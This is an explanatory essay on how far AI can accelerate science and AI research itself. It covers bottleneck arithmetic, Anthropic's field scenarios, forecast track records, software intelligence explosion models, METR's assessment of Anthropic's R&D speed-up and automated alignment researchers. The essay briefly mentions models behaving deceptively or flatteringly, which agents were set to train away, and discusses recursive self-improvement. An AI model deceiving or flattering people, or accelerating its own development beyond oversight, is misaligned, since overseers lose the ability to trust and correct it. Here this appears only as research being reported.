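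The formula, known as Amdahl's law, comes from computer engineering, where f is the part of a program that can't be split among processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. In that setting, f is the part of a task that is new enough to need human thought, and adding agents doesn't shorten it. The paper also describes a more hopeful alternative, Gustafson's law, in which people use the extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one sooner.

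### When people and money move

A field's output depends on how many projects it finishes as well as how long each one takes. A field of 100 researchers might have 40 in laboratories and 60 at desks. If each project needs four person-months of laboratory work and six of desk work, the field finishes ten projects a month.

If AI takes over nearly all the desk work and people stay in their current jobs, the field still finishes ten projects a month, because the 40 laboratory workers were already busy. If the other 60 retrain and join them, and there is enough equipment for everyone, the field finishes 25 a month, which is the 2.5-fold limit. Reaching that limit therefore requires most of the workforce to change jobs.

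To finish more than 2.5 times as many projects as before, the field must reduce the laboratory work in each one. Faster analysis may help by letting researchers simulate an experiment before deciding whether to run it, or learn more from each set of measurements. If laboratory work falls from four person-months per project to three, 100 people can finish about 33 projects a month, 3.3 times as many as before.

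Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, every project needs laboratory and desk work in fixed proportions. Higher values mean that a field can shift further towards whichever has become cheaper. Suppose the budget is fixed, laboratory work keeps its old price and desk work falls to a fraction c of its old price. If f is the share of the budget that originally went to laboratory work, and σ is less than 1, output rises by a factor of

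(f + (1 − f)c^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

If desk work takes no time, this reduces to f^(−1/(1−σ)). With f = 0.4, the limit is 2.5 when σ is 0 and 6.25 when σ is 0.5. The limit depends heavily on σ, which is hard to know in advance because nobody can be sure which experiments better analysis would make unnecessary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar assumption about research on AI itself, with σ between 0 and 1.

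### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise output in different fields. The study draws on 207,049 research sessions with Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code, from August and September 2026. It also uses a survey of 528 scientists and a data set on how researchers divide their time among 7,262 tasks.

A language model sorted the sessions by field and task. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time (박정환, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*). The results for broad categories are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks.

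Scientists mostly used Claude for work that was already on a computer. Data analysis takes up 27.6% of research time but accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but accounted for about 12% of sessions with either product. The scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities, so they use the tools least for the work where they think progress matters most.

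Anthropic then estimated how much work AI could take over with its current abilities if everyone used it. A language model compared research tasks in pairs to rank them by how well AI could do them. The researchers combined this ranking with the scientists' views of how much AI could contribute. They estimated that AI could take over 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

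The saving also depends on what AI costs. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) gives the assumptions: a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of a researcher's work. So $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour. If AI takes over a share a of the hours, the cost of a project falls to

1 − a + (6/95)a

of its old level. At the two ends of the range, 27% and 52%, a fixed budget then pays for 1.34 and 1.95 times as many projects. Anthropic's own figures are 1.35 for art and 2.02 for statistics, so this simple saving seems to explain most of the gain at current abilities.

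Anthropic also modelled two scenarios with more capable AI. The table shows output as a multiple of today's, for the same research budget.

| Field | Current abilities, used by everyone | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

The limit near 16 comes from the price of AI, since 95/6 is 15.8. If that price halved, output in a field with no physical work would double again. In the table, going from 75% to 100% automation roughly doubles output in computer science, because at 75% people still do the remaining quarter at the old price.

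In chemistry, biology and materials science, physical work takes up about 40% of research time. With laboratory and desk work in fixed proportions, the formula above gives an increase of only 2.3 times, slightly below the 2.5 limit because AI still costs something. Setting σ at 0.5 gives 3.3 times, within Anthropic's range of 3 to 4. This calculation is much simpler than Anthropic's, with only two kinds of work, but it shows that an increase above 2.5 times requires researchers to move to the physical work and each unit of output to use less of it than before.

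The benefit of a lower AI price also depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, halving the price again would raise output in a laboratory field from 3.3 to 3.9 times today's level, while it would double output in a field with no physical work.

As Radar Digital points out, the model doesn't fully include spending on equipment and materials. Suppose these take half of a laboratory's budget and don't get cheaper, and the other half pays for labour, 40% of which is physical. Only 30% of the budget then goes to work that AI can do. With σ still at 0.5, output rises to 1.7 times its original level instead of 3.3 times.

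Labour hours also differ from calendar time. A chemist may spend ten minutes setting up a reaction and then wait two days for it to finish. Hiring more people lets a laboratory run more reactions at once, but each still takes two days. Extra staff can't shorten a year-long treatment in a clinical trial either. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the field may do much more work without making discoveries much sooner.

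The study also doesn't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses. Its figures for how researchers divide their time exclude teaching and peer review, although non-research work takes up an estimated 63.4% of that time. A field that produced 16 times as many papers would need far more reviewing, and peer review could become a new bottleneck.

The last scenario also assumes a large improvement in AI. At current abilities, art and anthropology gain less than chemistry, even though they involve little physical work, because much of their work depends on interpretation. Anthropic found that AI's estimated ability at a task correlated at 0.78 with the task's suitability for reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can score the answer. The 15- to 16-fold scenario includes the arts and humanities, so it assumes that AI will also master work that a computer can't score. As 박정환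 notes, Anthropic's researchers present these results as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

### What scientists have experienced so far

Scientists report much smaller gains. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. A scientist who finishes a 45-hour week's work in 38 hours and spends the other seven on more of the same work would produce about 18% more.

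About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We'd expect backlogs to grow if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. If a laboratory comes up with 12 hypotheses a month and tests ten, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI helps it come up with 20 but it still tests only ten, the backlog grows by ten a month.

A long backlog can be useful if it lets researchers choose better experiments, but as with drug candidates, it helps much more when people can predict which ideas will succeed. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend substantial time checking AI's output and lean towards safer questions, both of which reduce the value of having more ideas. For the quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank, AI may also have sped up testing, or helped them rule out hypotheses without an experiment.

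The best evidence of what the same scientists would have done without AI, which surveys can't show, comes from a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The trial gave 400 quantitative social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents free access to Claude Code for two months. Compared with a control group, the scientists given access had begun 14% more empirical projects six months later, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

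| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Checking whether results hold up | 39% | 28% |

The trial measured the effect of offering the tool. Most of the 400 didn't use AI for these tasks, and many people in the control group did. Use differed by only 7 to 11 percentage points between the groups, so the effect on someone who changed how they worked could be much larger than 14%. Six months is also a short time to start and finish a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still produce one.

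Even so, the result suggests that bottlenecks also exist outside laboratories. Social scientists who analyse existing data have little physical work to do, but they still have to decide what the results mean, agree with co-authors and write a convincing paper. Anthropic also found that people who had adopted coding agents by the start of the study produced more research than those who hadn't. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools.

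*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they expected to complete research tasks faster. But people who signed up for the plan probably think better of AI than most scientists do, and faster tasks speed up a field only as far as its bottlenecks allow. Reading and writing made up over half of the average participant's scientific messages, yet a field whose slowest step is collecting samples wouldn't move much faster even if both became instant.

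### Why the forecasts differ

In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) says the early stages of this "compressed 21st century" are already visible. Two of its examples, new mathematical proofs and computational analyses that used to need a whole team, are desk work.

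Epoch AI took a more cautious view in *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025), which extrapolated existing trends in several fields. It predicted that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. The mathematics forecast was far too cautious, since Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. The biology forecast is harder to judge by the same standard, because answering questions about a protocol helps a scientist plan an experiment but somebody still has to carry it out.

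In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that faster work will speed up science at all. They argue that the number of published papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in progress. If the volume of research isn't what holds science back, producing more of it won't help much. It could even do harm if researchers can't keep up with the literature or if AI makes it easier to keep publishing within a flawed theory. Anthropic similarly warned, in its early 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists, that coding agents could worsen congestion in the scholarly record.

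These forecasts mostly differ in what they assume about slow stages. Amodei expects very capable AI to find ways around many of the limits he lists, such as slow experiments and regulation. Epoch's forecast is mainly about tasks done at a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan think the main bottleneck may be judging and absorbing new work, which extra output could slow down.

The forecast depends heavily on how much physical work is assumed to speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) takes maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones from optimistic scenarios in the literature. It then reports experts' views on how plausible these figures are and which factors would limit them in practice. The next table assumes that 40% of a project is physical work and that the rest becomes 100 times as fast.

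| Speed-up of the physical work | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times |
| 2 times | 4.9 times |
| 4 times | 9.4 times |
| 25 times | 45 times |

So Amodei's tenfold acceleration would need physical work to become about four times as fast, unless projects also came to need less of it. Reducing the amount of physical work is important to his argument, because he expects AI to invent better tools for measuring and altering cells, and a good enough tool can replace a long series of experiments. Most of the evidence so far is about whether AI can do a scientist's desk work well, which is a separate question from whether it can often invent such tools.

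Some practical measures could speed up the slow stages. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes outside laboratories that an AI system could order experiments from, much as a program calls an online service. It also suggests using AI to search health records for patients who could join a clinical trial, since recruitment is often slow. These measures would shorten queues and gaps between steps, but they would do less to shorten the time a disease takes to respond to treatment.

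Research may also keep getting harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that maintaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. If a laboratory field faced the same trend, a one-off tripling of its output would offset less than 20 years of increasing difficulty. A lasting acceleration would require AI to keep improving the research process, including the physical part.

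### The record of past forecasts

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had expected too little. The largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

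Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a proof, with a Lean version, for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

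Revenue grew faster than expected too. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

The size of the error depends on what people were asked and when. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025 and found that most forecasts were fairly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts for a single year had less time to go wrong, and many of the misses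 that Todd describes came from progress in 2026.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will be slow to master computer tasks. It is much weaker evidence about laboratory fields, because the misses were mainly in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. Mathematics is a field of research, but it involves almost no physical work, and proofs are unusually easy to check. By the 1/f formula, underestimating AI's abilities should cause forecasters to underestimate progress most in mathematics.

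Forecasters did better on outcomes that depend on the rest of the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This fits the idea that slow stages delay the effects of better AI, although it could also mean that the effects are only a few years away. Many laboratory projects take longer than eighteen months, and human trials of a drug take much longer, so it's too early to judge most forecasts about those fields.

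## AI research and the feedback from better models

AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to treat patients or grow crystals to test an idea. Someone with an idea for improving a model can write the code, train a small version and score it automatically, often within hours. The main difficulties are that experiments use compute, a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and it is hard to tell in advance which ideas deserve a test.

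AI research also differs from other sciences in that its product can do more of the research. A better language model can write the code for its successor and run the experiments, whereas a better protein model helps biologists but can't take over their work. If this feedback is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without any new computers, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If it is weak, AI speeds up research only temporarily.

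### When the feedback accelerates

Software efficiency is how much a model can do with a given amount of compute. When it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Let r be the number of doublings of software efficiency gained each time the total research ever done doubles. If S is software efficiency and R is that total, then

S ∝ R^r

To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of S also doubles the pace of research. Each doubling therefore takes

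2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 14 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.4, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 17 months, so some other limit would have to stop the process.

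This derivation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, but in practice researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling their number multiplies the pace by only 2^0.5, a 41% increase, the threshold is still r = 1, but r is now the long-run growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input. The two ratios move closer to 1, to 0.91 and 1.16.

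Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the same loop with compute held fixed. Three parameters drive its results, including r and the initial speed-up when AI first automates the research. A large initial speed-up can cause rapid progress even if r is below 1, but progress then slows.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r for AI doing its own research, so the estimates are based on people improving software. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared efficiency growth in four fields with the number of people publishing papers in them.

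| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges extend well below it. Each estimate uses a single average rate of improvement. The SAT figure looks the most favourable, but Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with Fichte's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

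The data for the chess program Stockfish were much better, with 255 measurements of its strength. The estimate of r for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Simply dividing Stockfish's 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in research input gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

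The input is also hard to define. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests the project completed each day, which measures experiments more than ideas. For the other fields they counted authors, although computing power for experiments was also growing. If some of the progress came from that extra compute, the estimates of r overstate what more researchers could achieve alone.

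*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1, though this is highly uncertain, and argues that new experiments would help more than further analysis of the same data. In reply, one reader favours studying the tasks that AI would have to automate, and whether AI is overcoming obstacles such as its need for many examples.

Research across the whole economy seems to have much lower returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) compared US productivity with the amount of research behind it. According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew 5.15% a year. Bloom's central estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.32. If AI did all the research in a field like that, and the number of AIs grew only as fast as the field's productivity, each doubling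 of productivity would take more than four times as long as the last.

The 0.32 figure is also uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data, they could not rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity. Both series rose steadily for decades, a problem that also weakens the historical slopes for weather forecasting and chess.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. With the computer-vision estimate of 1.44, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, but AI researchers running on the improved software would supply twice as much. Most sciences lack this feedback. In chemistry, for example, a discovery may make the next one harder to find without increasing the number of chemists.

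### The compute objection

An AI researcher that thinks faster still has to wait for its experiments to run. If the number of computers is fixed, compute could hold back AI research the way laboratory work holds back chemistry. The size of this effect depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

Suppose γ is compute's initial share of the contribution to research. If σ is below 1 and labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

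γ^(−σ/(1−σ))

When γ is 0.5, the limit is 2 for σ = 0.5, 16 for σ = 0.8 and 512 for σ = 0.9. These limits are stricter than those for a laboratory field with a fixed budget, because such a field could move money into its slow stage.

Whether the feedback accelerates depends on σ and γ as well as r. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the original condition, r > 1, to apply. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes r(1 − γ) > 1. With r at 1.4 and γ at one half, r(1 − γ) is 0.7, so progress slows down.

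In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other (σ) from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company should buy more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2 should use about 20% more compute per worker. The 27 yearly observations gave σ = 2.58, which means the two inputs replace each other easily.

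A second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, so it measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can afford. It gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two models conflict because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a full-scale experiment. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment becomes ten times more expensive. Companies moved their spending from wages towards compute over this period. In the first model, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper. In the second, they kept paying for an input that had become more expensive,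 as if they couldn't do without it.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of full-scale experiments is constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research.

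One reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether growth becomes explosive. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the largest models grow.

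Training compute, data and the human labour needed for tasks AI can't yet do could also run short, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't model limits on experiment and training compute, so its conditions for an explosion apply only if those limits aren't reached first.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

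METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

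The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

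METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Such factors can have large effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, while a fourth showed no acceleration. The faster improvement came with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and it didn't require AI to do the research.

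Outsiders can't check METR's attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence on why it sped up and how long this will last is much weaker.

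Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less than half of the credit. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means the compute used for research. If only labour grows, it must become 3.5 times as large to double the pace. If research compute grows in step with it, each only has to double. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become faster would want to buy more research compute to keep up with them. That is plausible, but it is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, not a measurement of what the company bought.

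If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of the progress in AI comes from larger training runs, so doubling the total would require software progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour because the easiest ideas are found first, and Cotra's rough guess is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

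This makes AI research look more like other sciences than its lack of laboratories would suggest. In chemistry, too, making desk work ten times faster only about doubles the pace of a project, and laboratory work limits any further gain. The limit is less clear in AI research, because better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. A twofold speed-up without a visible bottleneck counts against the strictest versions of the compute objection. For example, if σ were 0.5 and γ one half, research effort could at most double without extra compute, and Cotra already estimates a two- to threefold speed-up in software progress. But compute may become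 a bottleneck later, and Tadepalli's argument, if correct, means that compute didn't stay on its old trend. Davidson adds that some useful algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs, which software improvements alone couldn't provide.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

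In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

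In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is a forecast by people with unusually good information, but it is weaker evidence that AI had already caused a doubling. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

Neither the threshold nor METR's estimate is good evidence of how quickly AI is becoming useful to other scientists. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and a model can improve rapidly on these while a biologist's hardest problem is still deciding what to measure. Mathematicians and programmers are likely to benefit sooner, because a computer can check much of their work.

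### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on different parts of the research. AI agents in one study could run experiments to score their own ideas, while models in the other had to judge ideas without testing them.

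In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one.

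Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI agents' best methods worked for all ten bad behaviours. These methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

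The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The result is better evidence that making many cheap attempts helps than that the agents had better ideas. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, while one human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

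Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that human direction adds little when a score is available. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so somebody had to assemble a set of tests that together captured the real goal.

The same approach should also work in other research with short, automatically scored experiments, such as designing learned weather models. If each method takes 30 minutes to train, five agents can train 150 methods in 15 hours. The approach would be much slower in a biology laboratory. If each experiment took two weeks, 150 experiments would take more than a year even with five running at once, and faster agents would hardly shorten that time.

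### Judging ideas before testing them

When tests are expensive, researchers must choose well among ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

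The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Because the test used so few pairs, the model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and may be little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

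The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues obtained it by taking each proposal's score from a different researcher and checking which was higher. A more usual measure, which compares scores from the same person, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was 53%, so even experts often disagree about which ideas are good. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

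The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. A model could disagree with the experts and be right, but nobody has run the proposed projects to find out.

Still, the two studies together suggest that AI's speed-up will be hardest to reproduce in fields where few ideas can be tested. An agent with poor judgement can make progress in AI research if it can test 150 ideas. A drug company can afford very few Phase III trials, so if an AI system proposed more drugs but couldn't identify the best ones, people would have to make the hardest decision, which is choosing the drugs to test.
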